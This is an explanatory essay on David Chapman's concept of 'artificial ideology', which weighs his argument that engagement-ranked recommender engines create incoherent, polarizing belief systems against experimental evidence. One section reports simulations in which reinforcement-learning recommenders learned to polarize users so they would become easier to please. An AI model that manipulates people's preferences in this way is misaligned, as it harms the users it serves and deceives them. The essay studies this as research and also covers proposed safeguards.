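# "Artificial ideology": David Chapman's argument that recommender engines create polarizing belief systems

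## What does Chapman mean by "artificial ideology"?

In his 2023 web book *Better without AI*, David Chapman uses "artificial ideology" to mean an incoherent, polarizing belief system that nobody set out to create. These systems form because recommender engines, the software that picks what people see next on sites such as Facebook and YouTube, favor whatever wins attention. In *Fluidity*, the podcast in which Matt Arnold reads the book aloud, Chapman describes "new viral ideologies, created unintentionally by recommender systems." He counts them among the major risks of AI, fears they could cause social collapse, and tells readers they can resist.

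Chapman has a PhD in artificial intelligence from MIT, wrote an earlier book on the field, *Vision, Instruction, and Action*, and later founded and sold a biotech informatics company. He is better known for his web books, above all *Meaningness*, a work in progress about purpose, ethics, self and society. It includes a long history of how shared systems of meaning broke down in the West, which makes parts of his later book on AI easier to follow.

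### How a recommender engine chooses

Vendrov and Nixon, in an essay for the effective altruism movement, define recommender systems as software that helps users choose among many items, usually by narrowing them to a few. Their central examples are the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix, Twitter and Instagram. Search engines are a less central case. A textbook chapter, Manning's *Recommendations, recommender systems, and components*, lists three main kinds of data that these systems use: facts about the content, records of people's behavior, and the current context, such as the time of day.

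On a social media feed the process runs roughly as follows. The software gathers a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and often some from strangers. For each post, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this particular user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. The platform has given each response a weight, and the post's score is the weighted sum:

score = (weight of a click × chance of a click) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

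Posts with the highest scores appear at the top of the screen. For example, a user might have a 10% chance of clicking on a neighbor's holiday photographs and a 1% chance of replying to them, but a 6% chance of clicking on an insult to the user's political party and a 4% chance of replying to it. If a click counts for 1 and a reply for 10, the photographs score 0.20 and the insult 0.46, so the user sees the insult first. Real systems include many other factors, such as penalties for posts that users report, but the basic score doesn't depend on whether a post is true or fits with the post above it.

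The responses in that formula, such as clicks, replies, shares, and viewing time, are usually called engagement. Platforms pursue it for money. Manning's *AI for content curation and community building* explains that companies use recommenders to increase both engagement and revenue, and includes a case study in which recommendations saved $1 billion in churn, the business lost when customers leave. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts in order of time, without predicting responses, so researchers often use it as the comparison when they study the effects of ranking.

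The user's response to the top post becomes data for the next round. This feedback matters to Chapman's argument because a system that only catered to existing tastes could spread an ideology but could hardly create one. Machidon (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorethics* that recommenders shape people's preferences as well as reflect them. Writers adapt too. Someone whose angry posts reach ten times as many readers as their calm ones has a reason to write more angry ones, even if the engine doesn't change what readers want.

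### Artificial, incoherent, polarizing

Chapman calls these ideologies "artificial" because machines select the posts that form them, although people write the posts, and because nobody intends the result. A newspaper editor also selects from what other people write, but the editor knows what line the paper takes, and people can argue with the editor about it. A recommender engine has no line. Engineers choose its weights and their employers profit from the result, so the pursuit of attention is intended even though the belief system it produces is not. More generally, Chapman thinks it is a mistake to treat human-like agency as the only dangerous kind, since AI can do the sort of harm an agent would do without having anything like a human purpose.

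In older propaganda, people thought up the ideas and refined their appeal, and technology spread them. Poleg recalls in *The rise of synthetic ideology* that radio carried Nazi ideology to German households in the 1930s, and that Joseph Goebbels supported the development of cheap receivers so that every worker could own one. On Chapman's account, software now does much of the refining by testing huge numbers of messages on huge numbers of users and keeping those that get the best reactions.

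Incoherence is harder to define. When thinkers or a party work out an ideology, they give it a logic, or at least claim to. A libertarian who opposes conscription, drug prohibition and rent control can give a single reason for all three, and an opponent can attack that reason. By contrast, take an invented case in which people who reply angrily to posts about gas stoves also tend to reply to posts about a vaccine, a foreign war and the casting of a film. An engine that detects the overlap will show all four subjects to the same users. After some months, a person's opinion on stoves may predict their opinion on the war. The opinions go together because the same people react to both subjects, though no premise connects them.

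The difference is one of degree. Party programs also come from bargains between groups that want different things, and many loyal voters could not derive one plank from another. But a party has people whose job is to reconcile the planks, or to make up a story in which they belong together, while a feed has nobody doing this.

The chapter that closes the book's account of disaster is titled "Social Collapse: Apocalyptic Incoherence," and Chapman had been using the idea of incoherence for years. In the part of *Meaningness* called "Meaningness and Time," he describes modernity as an attempt, over a few centuries, to organize culture, society and the self around systems that claimed a firm foundation. When people lost confidence in those systems, countercultures and then subcultures tried to replace them, and both failed. What remains is the "atomized mode," a stream of fragments of meaning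 without context, which Chapman sums up as "Twitter, in other words." The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Atomization and Identity* quotes his claim that in such a culture "intensity—shock, novelty, extremes—substitutes for structure." People have no shared principles for comparing the value of things, so the item with the strongest immediate emotional pull wins.

That is close to a description of ranking by engagement, and Chapman describes the two in similar words. The blog post *A heap of broken images* (Drossbucket, 2020) quotes his earlier claim that cultures, societies and selves now "shatter into tiny jagged shards." In the AI book, he writes that AI systems have a "proven ability to shatter societies and cultures." An artificial ideology therefore seems to be incoherent in the same way as the atomized mode, in which people strongly hold fragments that no system connects.

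Chapman's own chronology complicates this reading, because he dates the trouble to well before any recommender engine. Writing in *Meaningness* about an earlier crisis, he notes that composers gave up tonality, writers gave up grammar and punctuation, and at the extreme the arts became incoherent, anticipating the atomized mode. He says subcultures stopped working around 2000, and Facebook didn't introduce its news feed until 2006. The engines therefore arrived in a culture that was already fragmenting. They may have sped up the process or given it a political direction, but they cannot have created all of the incoherence.

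"Polarizing" can mean that two camps move further apart on policy, which political scientists call issue polarization, or that they come to dislike each other more, which they call affective polarization. Either can happen without the other. Chapman seems to mean affective polarization, since he talks of shattering societies, and an incoherent ideology would be awkward to place on a scale of policy positions. In connection with the chapter "What an AI apocalypse may look like," Chapman (2023) refers to Scott Alexander's short story "Sort By Controversial," in which programmers build a model to write controversial posts. It produces statements that some readers find obviously true and others find obviously monstrous, and colleagues who had got along turn on each other. Alexander's fictional program writes its own material, whereas a recommender engine can only choose among things that people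 or other programs have posted, but the selection pressure and the imagined result are similar.

Whether the outcome counts as an "ideology" depends on the definition. McGrath (2025), in *The Insidious Ambiguity of "Ideology"*, finds that Marxists use the word for rationalizations that serve somebody's interest, that a tradition she calls prudentialist uses it for pseudoscientific totalitarian zealotry, and that social scientists use it for political outlooks generally. Chapman's term only partly fits the Marxist sense. The beliefs increase the platform's revenue, but they don't justify the platform, and a user who is furious at technology companies may be as profitable as any other. The term also only partly fits the prudentialist sense, because the believers are zealous but don't claim to be scientific. It fits the social scientists' broad sense better, although this kind of outlook lacks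 the internal order that people usually expect.

### The term's place in the book

*Better without AI* covers what sort of AI people ought to fear, then possible disasters, what can be done, and the kind of future readers might want. Chapman (2023) discusses the danger in "Apocalypse now," where he argues that current AI systems already do harm and pose apocalyptic risks even if the technology develops no further. "Spurn artificial ideology" comes later, as the fifth of seven recommended actions. The others are to end digital surveillance, to develop and mandate intrinsic cybersecurity, to mistrust machine learning, to fight unsafe AI with science and engineering, to recognize that AI is probably net harmful, and to create a negative public image for it. Several of these call for legislation or technical work, but individual readers can try to spurn an ideology on their own.

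Chapman wryly uses the term "moderate apocalypse" for anything short of extinction, up to the worst wars and oppressions in history. As he describes it, the field of AI ethics deals with states and powerful corporations that use present-day systems to classify individuals unfairly, especially where this repeats old patterns of discrimination. AI safety deals with hypothetical future systems that could kill everyone. Chapman thinks it would be wrong to dismiss either concern, but he argues that a broad range of dangers lies between them. He considers these dangers more consequential than those AI ethics focuses on and more likely than those AI safety focuses on, and he thinks neither field has proposed much that would plausibly help.

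Artificial ideology fits the middle position. The technology already exists, as it does in the cases that AI ethics studies, but the supposed victim is a whole society rather than an individual, such as an applicant whom a bank's software turns down. More work already occupied this position than Chapman suggests. Vendrov and Nixon had argued for work on "aligned" recommender systems, meaning ones that serve what their users actually value, partly because they expected it to help with the alignment of much more capable AI. The notes to the audio edition of "Apocalypse now" recommend an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an introduction to the literature on recommender alignment. Chapman adds the claims that recommender engines produce ideologies and that these ideologies could bring down a society.

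### How far the term has spread

Other writers have hardly taken up Chapman's term. Poleg's "synthetic ideology" is similar but has no apparent connection to it. Outside the book and its audio edition, the only discussion that uses "artificial ideology" in Chapman's sense appears to be a thread on the community site MetaFilter, which chavenet (2025), in *Moderate apocalypses*, started by posting the book's own description. One of the thread's 21 comments, by klangklangston, mentions "artificial ideologies" and says that part of the book is where the commenter stopped trusting the rest. klangklangston objects that Chapman has a deterministic idea of how beliefs and political institutions work, and that his hostility to ideology flatters readers who like to think they are above politics.

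Another commenter in the thread, Anonymous Function, objects to the "artificial" half of the term, arguing that Chapman stretches "AI" to cover search results, a shop's suggestions, web advertising and the conduct of corporations. The objection is weak for recommenders, because the engines behind large feeds run on machine learning, and Vendrov and Nixon use the category just as broadly. It has more force against the leap from "AI" to "apocalypse," since a reader can accept that a bookshop's suggestions are AI without accepting that they are dangerous.

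klangklangston's point about flattery raises a problem with applying the definition. An ideology counts as artificial because of how it arose, and a belief does not carry its history on its face. One person may have picked up a slogan from a ranked feed and another from a grandmother. To show that recommender engines produced a set of beliefs, someone would have to compare people who had the ranking with similar people who did not. Without a comparison of that kind, "artificial ideology" is an easy label to stick on whatever the other side happens to believe.

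## How does the book get from recommender engines to catastrophe without superintelligence?

Superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, has no role in Chapman's argument. He starts from software that billions of people already use and arrives at the collapse of a society. In numbered steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Recommender engines are AI.
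2. They optimize for attention.
3. Divisive material wins more attention than other material.
4. People absorb what the engines show them and act on it.
5. When enough people do this, the institutions that a society depends on degrade.
6. So present AI is already harmful, and it could be catastrophic without any further advance.

The first four premises are enough to support the claim about harm, but the claim about catastrophe also needs the fifth. A reader could reasonably believe that feeds make people angrier and more confused without believing that governments will fall as a result.

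Chapman argues most for premises 1 and 5, supporting premise 1 with several chapters on what makes an AI dangerous and premise 5 with scenarios. Premise 2 needs little defense, since the companies describe their own systems in much the same way. He seems largely to assume premises 3 and 4, the two that researchers can most easily test, and he treats them as settled when he calls the power of AI to shatter societies "proven."

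Chapman's argument doesn't depend much on whether recommender engines count as "AI." A reader who prefers to call them "statistics" can cross out "AI" in premise 1 and leave the next four premises unchanged. The conclusion would then be a warning about statistical software, which would be just as alarming if true. But we could learn less from it about chatbots and other kinds of AI, and Chapman wants to draw lessons about those too.

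### Harm without a mind

According to the chapter summaries on Chartable, a podcast directory, Chapman finds agency a nebulous idea and thinks AI could be dangerous even without "real" agency. His argument therefore doesn't require a machine that pursues its own goals against human ones, as many AI disaster stories do, and it isn't answered by many skeptics' reply that machines can't have goals. He also doubts that a dangerous AI would need some special mental feature, such as self-awareness. Because nobody has a coherent account of what that feature is or does, he suggests treating it as in the eye of the beholder and mostly irrelevant to risk.

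The episode on agency links to a video of white blood cells that seem to act on purpose. A white blood cell follows a chemical trail to a bacterium, engulfs it and kills it without having any concept of a bacterium. Chapman calls the AI equivalent "agent-like harms in inhuman ways" in Fluidity's *Diverse Forms Of Agency* (2023).

A recommender engine can do such harm simply by learning from its users' responses. Over many rounds, it selects more of whatever raises the score it optimizes. If quarrels raise the score, it fills the feed with quarrels, much as a propagandist would, although no part of the software represents the aim of dividing a country.

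Chapman thinks power is what matters. He says superintelligence should scare us only to the extent that it grants superpowers, and the same test applies to much dumber systems. Timon Ruban, who reviewed Chapman's book on Goodreads, found this one of the book's more convincing ideas. As he puts it, new technology creates new pools of power, which should worry you whether a mind-like AI or an evil neighbor exploits them. A recommender engine needs only enough intelligence to predict clicks, but it has a lot of power when it chooses much of what billions of people read.

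Chapman's rhetoric sometimes brings back the villain that his chapters on agency had removed. One chapter is titled "At war with the machines," and in another he blames our poor thinking about the future on "unimaginably powerful evil artificial intelligences" that control our brains. He may be joking, at least in part, but "war" and "evil" normally imply an enemy that has a will and knows it is fighting.

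It also draws attention away from people who do have intentions. Crooked Timber's *"The Algorithm" is the only critique of "The Algorithm"* quotes the anthropologist Nick Seaver: "The Facebook algorithm doesn't exist; Facebook exists." On this view, talk about the algorithm is really talk about the company's decisions. In chavenet's MetaFilter thread, a reader called Molesome similarly asked whether capitalism isn't the root evil, if the fuel for the apocalypse is data that companies collect for advertising.

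Chapman could accept much of this. He calls databases of personal information a main resource for harmful AI and says that most funding for AI research comes from the advertising industry. The pursuit of advertising revenue explains why premise 2 is true, and the engine explains how that pursuit can lead to beliefs that nobody at the company chose. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know what the same business would have done without the engine. Newspapers were already selling fear and outrage in the nineteenth century without one. If advertising plus human editors would have produced the same ideologies, then AI is incidental and Chapman's argument fails at premise 1 after all, though for a different reason than the one about vocabulary.

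### How selection builds a bundle

A recommender engine could link two unrelated issues. Suppose, as an invented example, that a platform has 10,000 users and 2,000 of them react to angry posts about issue A. Of those 2,000, 30% also happen to react to posts about issue B, compared with 10% of everyone else. Showing a post about B to 1,000 of the people who react to A then gets 300 reactions, while showing it to 1,000 other users gets 100.

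Suppose the other post competing for the same place on the screen is a recipe that 20% of all users react to. The engine shows the B post to the A-reactors, because 30% is higher than 20%, and the recipe to everyone else, because 20% is higher than 10%. If all 10,000 users had seen the B post, 1,400 would have reacted, including 800 with no interest in A. When the engine ranks the posts, only 600 react, all of them A-reactors, so a modest statistical overlap looks perfect to anyone on the platform.

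Someone who writes about B then finds that the whole audience also cares about A, and starts to mention A. Readers who see the two together every day may come to feel that they belong together. People produce varied content and the engine selects from it, so A and B can become linked even though no principle connects them.

The example leaves out two steps that Chapman's argument needs. Users can react to a post without agreeing with it, so it takes another round of selection, this time among posts for and against B, to give the group a shared position. Polarization also requires a second group of users to end up with an opposing bundle.

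Feedback between recommendations and users' choices doesn't automatically produce polarization. Pluralistic (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow's blog, describes a demonstration by a data scientist named Leek, who starts with a varied catalog of things such as cuisines or genres and lets users choose from a standard algorithm's recommendations. The most common choice is shown more, so people pick it more, and after a few rounds the catalog "collapses onto one dominant option." This uniformity is close to the opposite of what Chapman fears. The difference probably lies in whose choices the engine learns from. If everyone's choices feed one ranking, everyone is shown what the majority prefers, but if the engine learns separately about A-reactors and other users, each group can get its own dominant option. Chapman's argument therefore depends on personalization as well as on the pursuit of attention.

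The book's argument also depends on division being profitable. That assumption isn't needed in Scott Alexander's story "Sort By Controversial" (2018), where a program's goal is to write divisive posts. Its programmers train it on the discussion site Reddit, then have it write posts that would rank highest when a reader sorts the site by controversy. Alexander calls the results "scissor statements," and the narrator later suspects that such statements cause national controversies.

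Reddit really does have such a setting. In the code that the site used to publish, the score was:

controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^(smaller count ÷ larger count)

A post with 500 upvotes and 500 downvotes scores 1,000 to the power of 1, which is 1,000. A post with 900 upvotes and 100 downvotes scores 1,000 to the power of one ninth, or about 2. An engine that counts responses would treat the two posts alike, since both got 1,000, so the story is a poor model of an ordinary feed. Ranking by engagement rewards a post for getting readers to respond, whether or not it splits them. Whether splitting them increases responses is a factual question, so premise 3 needs evidence of its own.

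### Can an engine profit by changing its users?

In the example above, the engine finds what people already respond to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that software built to maximize clicks can do better by changing people's preferences to make them easier to predict. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. In *Apocalypse now*, Chapman (2023) recommends an interview with Russell.

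A made-up example shows how an engine could get more clicks by turning a moderate user into a partisan. Suppose a moderate normally clicks on 5 of every 10 posts, while a committed partisan clicks on 9 of every 10 partisan posts. Converting the moderate takes one batch of 10 posts, most of which the user dislikes, so it gets only 3 clicks. An engine that maximizes clicks on the next batch alone will never do this, because 3 is less than 5. Over two batches, however, converting the user gets 3 + 9 = 12 clicks, compared with 10 for leaving the user alone. After ten batches, the totals are 84 and 50.

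The engine's time horizon therefore matters a great deal. Training a system only to predict the next click creates no direct incentive to convert anyone, though the system may do so by accident. Reinforcement learning does create that incentive, because the software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the largest total reward.

Researchers tested this on simulated users between 2020 and 2022. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh used a common reinforcement learning method to recommend political content. Without being programmed to do so, it consistently learned Russell's strategy of polarizing users with early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more reliably. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had earlier found that a system could start to exploit its influence on users after a seemingly harmless change, such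 as adding a second learning process that tuned the first.

These results give the argument only limited support. The simulated users' opinions shift because the programmers wrote a rule that makes them shift. The simulations show that if recommendations can change people's views in a way that makes them easier to please, an engine that optimizes for long-term results can learn to do this. They can't show that real people respond this way, so premise 4 remains an assumption, as it is in Chapman's argument. The results also don't apply directly to an engine that ranks posts one click at a time.

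One early reader, who liked much of the book, thought Chapman was too quick to dismiss alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people actually want, as abstract and unconcerned with plausible dangers. The reader has a point, because Russell is a leading figure in that field and his worry about clicks is a textbook alignment problem, in which the software maximizes a measurable stand-in for what users value. Researchers in the field have also proposed remedies. In 2022 Carroll, Dragan, Hadfield-Menell and Russell trained a model to estimate, before deployment, how a recommender would shift people's preferences, and then penalized shifts outside a range they considered safe. In their simulations, the resulting systems avoided manipulation and still got engagement. Chapman himself recommends the interview as a way into work on "recommender alignment," which is hard to reconcile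 with dismissing alignment theory in general.

Premise 4 attracts the sharpest criticism from klangklangston, the MetaFilter reader who called Chapman's view of belief deterministic. klangklangston also thinks the idea of recommenders causing an apocalypse rests on an "overly-online" view of human behavior, and that Chapman wildly underestimates how adaptable people are. But the argument doesn't depend on determinism, because selection needs only a difference in the odds. In the example of A and B, 70% of the people who react to A ignore the posts about B, and the bundle still forms among the rest.

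The other two objections are harder to answer. Many people spend little time on feeds, or use them mainly to look at family photos. Chapman could reply that a catastrophe doesn't require everyone to be affected, because party activists, journalists and officials spend a lot of time online and have more influence than most. That is plausible, but it adds a premise to his argument. People may also adapt. They have learned to ignore spam and discount tabloid headlines, and may learn to discount a feed. The engine would adjust to their new behavior too, probably faster than they change it, but Chapman's argument doesn't establish whether people could still learn to resist its influence.

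### From beliefs to collapse

Chapman (2023) warns in *Who is in control of AI?* that it may already be too late to shut down the existing systems that could destroy civilization. Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because engineers can turn off a recommender engine's ranking, and several platforms let users choose a chronological feed.

The claim makes more sense if it means that the people who could turn ranking off have incentives not to. An executive who turned it off for everybody would risk losing users and advertising revenue to competitors, and shareholders could replace that executive. Politicians might step in, but many of them reach voters through the same feeds. These incentives are a serious problem, but they differ from the loss of control that AI safety researchers usually have in mind, in which a machine resists people trying to stop it. Governments have overcome bad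 incentives before, in industries such as tobacco.

Chapman says in the book's blurb that AI systems we can't understand already make major social and cultural decisions for us, and that this may crush our ability to make sense of the world. People might then sink into "pervasive helplessness," or they might revolt against the machines and destroy systems they need to survive. In his introduction, he imagines the first outcome, with governments taking radical actions that make no sense to their own leaders, companies unable to understand their own strategies, and once-respected sources publishing persuasive nonsense.

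In one of the book's fuller scenarios, companies optimize generative models, which write new material instead of choosing among existing posts, for engagement. The most engaging material stirs people into political activism, which escalates into a world war. Each step gets more attention than the alternatives did, and no machine in the story wants a war or understands what one is. The scenario goes somewhat beyond recommender engines because it adds the writing machine from Alexander's story. That was a mild extrapolation when Chapman was writing, and companies have since made generative models far more capable.

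Another early reader found one of the detailed scenarios absurd, then learned from the next chapter that Chapman had intended it to be. The absurdity fits his theory, because if the ideologies are incoherent, the conflicts they cause needn't be about anything sensible. But it also makes the scenarios hard to criticize, since a reader who objects that a step is silly seems only to confirm his point.

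Chapman says that scenarios in which AI degrades critical institutions to the point of collapse seem to him "not just likely, but well under way." At best, the scenarios show that this could happen. To show that it is already happening, he would need to measure how well specific institutions work, such as courts, legislatures or public health agencies, and separate the effect of recommenders from the effects of war, recession and bad government.

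Kasirzadeh, who also worked on the simulated recommenders, gives a more careful version of premise 5 in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts a single decisive event initiated by a very powerful AI with an "accumulative" path, in which locally significant disruptions build up, interact, and gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and networks of trust. Once these are fragile enough, a modest shock sets off failures that spread among them, because each depends on the others. For example, an election dispute that a healthy society would settle in court might frighten markets, which would weaken the government that has to settle the dispute.

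This explains how small harms could add up to a large one, and why the years before a collapse might look fairly normal, but it is still a hypothesis. Kasirzadeh is also describing an irreversible collapse of civilization, while Chapman is mostly thinking of moderate apocalypses on the scale of the world wars, from which the world recovered at terrible cost. Chapman's version is easier to believe because it requires the mechanism to do less damage.

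Other readers doubt predictions of catastrophe in general. One pointed out that such predictions have a poor record and that most technologies turn out to matter less than people expected. This is a reason to start out skeptical, but it can't settle a particular case, and Chapman says much the same about disasters that other people predict. klangklangston complains more specifically that Chapman doesn't think through how likely his scenarios are, and so oversells some far-fetched ones.

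Rough numbers would help here. If someone gives premises 3, 4 and 5 a 70% chance each, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. At 30% each, it is below 3%. People with either set of estimates could find every scenario in the book plausible, but those with the higher estimates have a reason to reorganize public life around the danger, while the others may have more urgent concerns.

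## Do recommender engines polarize people and scramble their beliefs?

Researchers have run experiments on real platforms that make these estimates less speculative. They bear on three separate claims: that ranking by engagement favors divisive posts, that divisive posts change the people who read them, and that the resulting beliefs are new and incoherent. Each claim could be true even if the next is false. People might read a feed full of insults without being changed by it, and a feed might make two parties loathe each other without making their beliefs any more or less coherent.

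### Does ranking favor divisive posts?

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified divisive content in early 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts the ranking had chosen for each person, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

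The ranked posts expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 standard deviations moves something from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.) Among political posts, the ranked ones were angrier by 0.75 standard deviations, which is a large difference. Participants also said the ranked posts made them feel worse about the other side.

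Users rated the engine's selection only slightly above the chronological one overall, and they rated its political posts lower than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. This fits Chapman's picture of software that holds people's attention without showing them what they would choose on reflection.

Ranking posts by users' considered judgment has its own problems, though. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same posts by what participants said they wanted to see, the feed showed less hostility toward the participants' own side but about as much toward the other side. People apparently object to political insults mostly when their own side is the target, so some of the demand for divisive posts is deliberate.

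It's less clear that hostility itself attracts attention. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, studied the same platform after it became X. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but the most hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. An engine could therefore spread hostility simply by promoting political posts.

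A recommender engine can also change whose posts people see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared ranked and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023. Ranking cut the share of posts from news organizations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from political activists from 22% to 27%. Entertainment accounts gained the most, rising from 42% to 52%, so ranking did not favor only political content.

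Facebook's engine behaved differently. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from a research institute at George Washington University, these users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. This suggests that Facebook's ranking had been showing people less political content and more uncivil content. Whether an engine favors divisive content seems to depend on the platform, how it weights posts and what people post there, but Chapman treats the effect as a general law.

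### Do divisive posts change the people who read them?

In the largest experiments, Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 people on each platform for three months. The chronological feed made no detectable difference to affective or issue polarization.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), from the same project, tested the theory that people become extreme because they hear mostly from their own side. In a sample of 23,377 users, the researchers reduced what the treated group saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups for three months. Such content made up 36% of what the treated group saw, compared with 54% for the control group. None of eight political attitudes changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. There may have been little to remove,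 since politics made up about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw, and the treatment reduced the share of uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81%.

Liu and colleagues (2025) got a similar result for video. In four experiments, nearly 9,000 people used a custom YouTube-like site with real YouTube videos. The researchers slanted the recommendations to imitate filter bubbles and "rabbit holes" that lead to ever more extreme material. Participants' policy attitudes hardly changed, although the exposure was too short to show what years of such recommendations might do.

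Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect when they directly changed users' exposure to hostile posts. In the summer of 2024, they had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds and added extra ones to others' for a week.

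On a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

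A longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found something similar. It followed 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X, for example by promoting posts that showed compassion or reasoning, or by adding reliable news. On average, these rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. That equals roughly two and a half years of growth in the gap, which has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Part of the reduction came from people feeling less warmly toward their own party, and support for partisan violence didn't change.

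The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether division is profitable. Under the alternative rankings, people spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. At least on X, the company's own ranking wasn't maximizing the time people spent there.

Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the feed ranked by its recommender engine or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, turning ranking on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, they became 7.4 percentage points more likely to lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Affective polarization didn't change. Among people who already used the ranked feed, turning it off changed none of these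 attitudes.

The researchers think this is because ranking introduced people to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept following. Someone who turns ranking off after years of use still sees posts from the accounts they found through it. If so, the Facebook experiments may have started too late, because they turned ranking off for people it had already influenced. But the people in the X experiment who started with a chronological feed had mostly chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

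### Why the experiments disagree

One week of treatment produced an effect on X, while three months produced none on Facebook, so duration doesn't explain the pattern. The type of change the researchers made probably matters more. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the flagged posts from view, while Nyhan and colleagues changed whom people heard from but barely changed how uncivil the posts were. The platforms also differ. About a third of what the X participants saw was political, partly because the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained very little politics.

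The choice of outcome can also hide an effect. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only affective polarization, they would have reported that X's engine had no effect. The average user moved in one direction, so their result isn't a clear case of polarization. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift, which would slightly widen the policy gap between the parties, but the sample was too small to be sure.

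The studies' results also differ less than their headlines suggest. The alternative rankings tested by Stray and colleagues reduced their overall index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Most of the Facebook estimates that Nyhan's team reported as null were within 0.03 of zero. Together, the experiments suggest that changing one person's feed for a few weeks or months has a small effect, and sometimes no detectable effect, on how that person feels about the other party.

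That leaves open what recommender engines do to a society. Suppose ranking makes everyone 10 degrees colder toward the other party. Suppose also that one of those degrees comes from the order of posts on a person's own screen, and the other nine come from politicians and journalists who have learned to write for ranked feeds and whose words also reach people through television and conversation. An experiment that gives half its participants a chronological feed would measure one degree whether or not the other nine existed, because those nine would affect both halves equally.

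Stray and colleagues say their design can't estimate such effects. They expect a platform-wide change to do more than their experiment did, because creators would adapt to the new ranking and less polarized users would share less polarizing posts. That is a reasonable guess, but the unmeasured nine degrees aren't evidence for artificial ideology.

Comparisons between large groups avoid part of this problem. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) used American election surveys going back to 1996 and found that polarization had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, especially the elderly. If recommender engines were the main cause, the young should have polarized fastest. Chapman could answer that retirees watch cable news whose producers use Twitter heavily. That may be right, but it can't explain the early years of the surveys, when there were no ranked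 feeds for producers to read.

Social networks may also divide people without a recommender engine. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a network whose users were language models with political profiles drawn from survey data. The users could post, repost and follow one another, and no software predicted what each would respond to. They still formed partisan clusters, and the most partisan users got more attention. Language models imitating voters are weak evidence about real voters, but the simulation shows that following and reposting could be enough to divide people.

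Engines might make a society look more polarized without changing anyone's mind. Sarkar (2024), in *Rational Silence and False Polarization*, describes a mathematical model in which people's opinions stay fixed and they choose only whether to speak, and how fiercely. They find speaking more rewarding when allies use fierce language and less rewarding when opponents do. People with extreme opinions speak up and moderates go quiet. A recommender that maximizes engagement can then sort users into communities that see a skewed sample of opinion. If legislators mistake what they read online for public opinion, they may act on a division that is mostly an illusion. The damage to institutions that Chapman describes could then happen without most people changing their beliefs, though so far this mechanism exists only in a model.

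### Are the beliefs new and incoherent?

Studies of polarization don't test this claim, Chapman's most distinctive, and a common measure could even give the opposite result. Nyhan and colleagues measured how consistently people's positions matched their side of politics, and found that seeing fewer like-minded posts made no clear difference. But a person who had fully absorbed an artificial ideology would score as very consistent, because the measure records whether opinions go together, while Chapman's complaint is that nothing justifies combining them.

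The political scientist Philip Converse drew this distinction in 1964, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. He used "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others, and he pointed out that it can arise without logic, because people can learn from politicians and commentators which opinions belong together.

In surveys from the late 1950s, Converse found little constraint of any kind among ordinary Americans. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), opinions on different domestic issues had an average association of 0.53 among candidates for Congress and 0.23 among the public. Only a few percent of the public actively used an abstract idea such as liberalism to judge parties and candidates.

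This is a problem for the claim that engines shatter belief systems, because most people didn't have much of a system to begin with. It is easier to imagine engines tightly linking people's loose opinions, as they do in the example of issues A and B. A country where everyone's views on stoves predict their views on a war may be harder to govern than one where people hold a mix of opinions and find different allies on each issue. If so, the danger is too much constraint among beliefs that have little logical connection.

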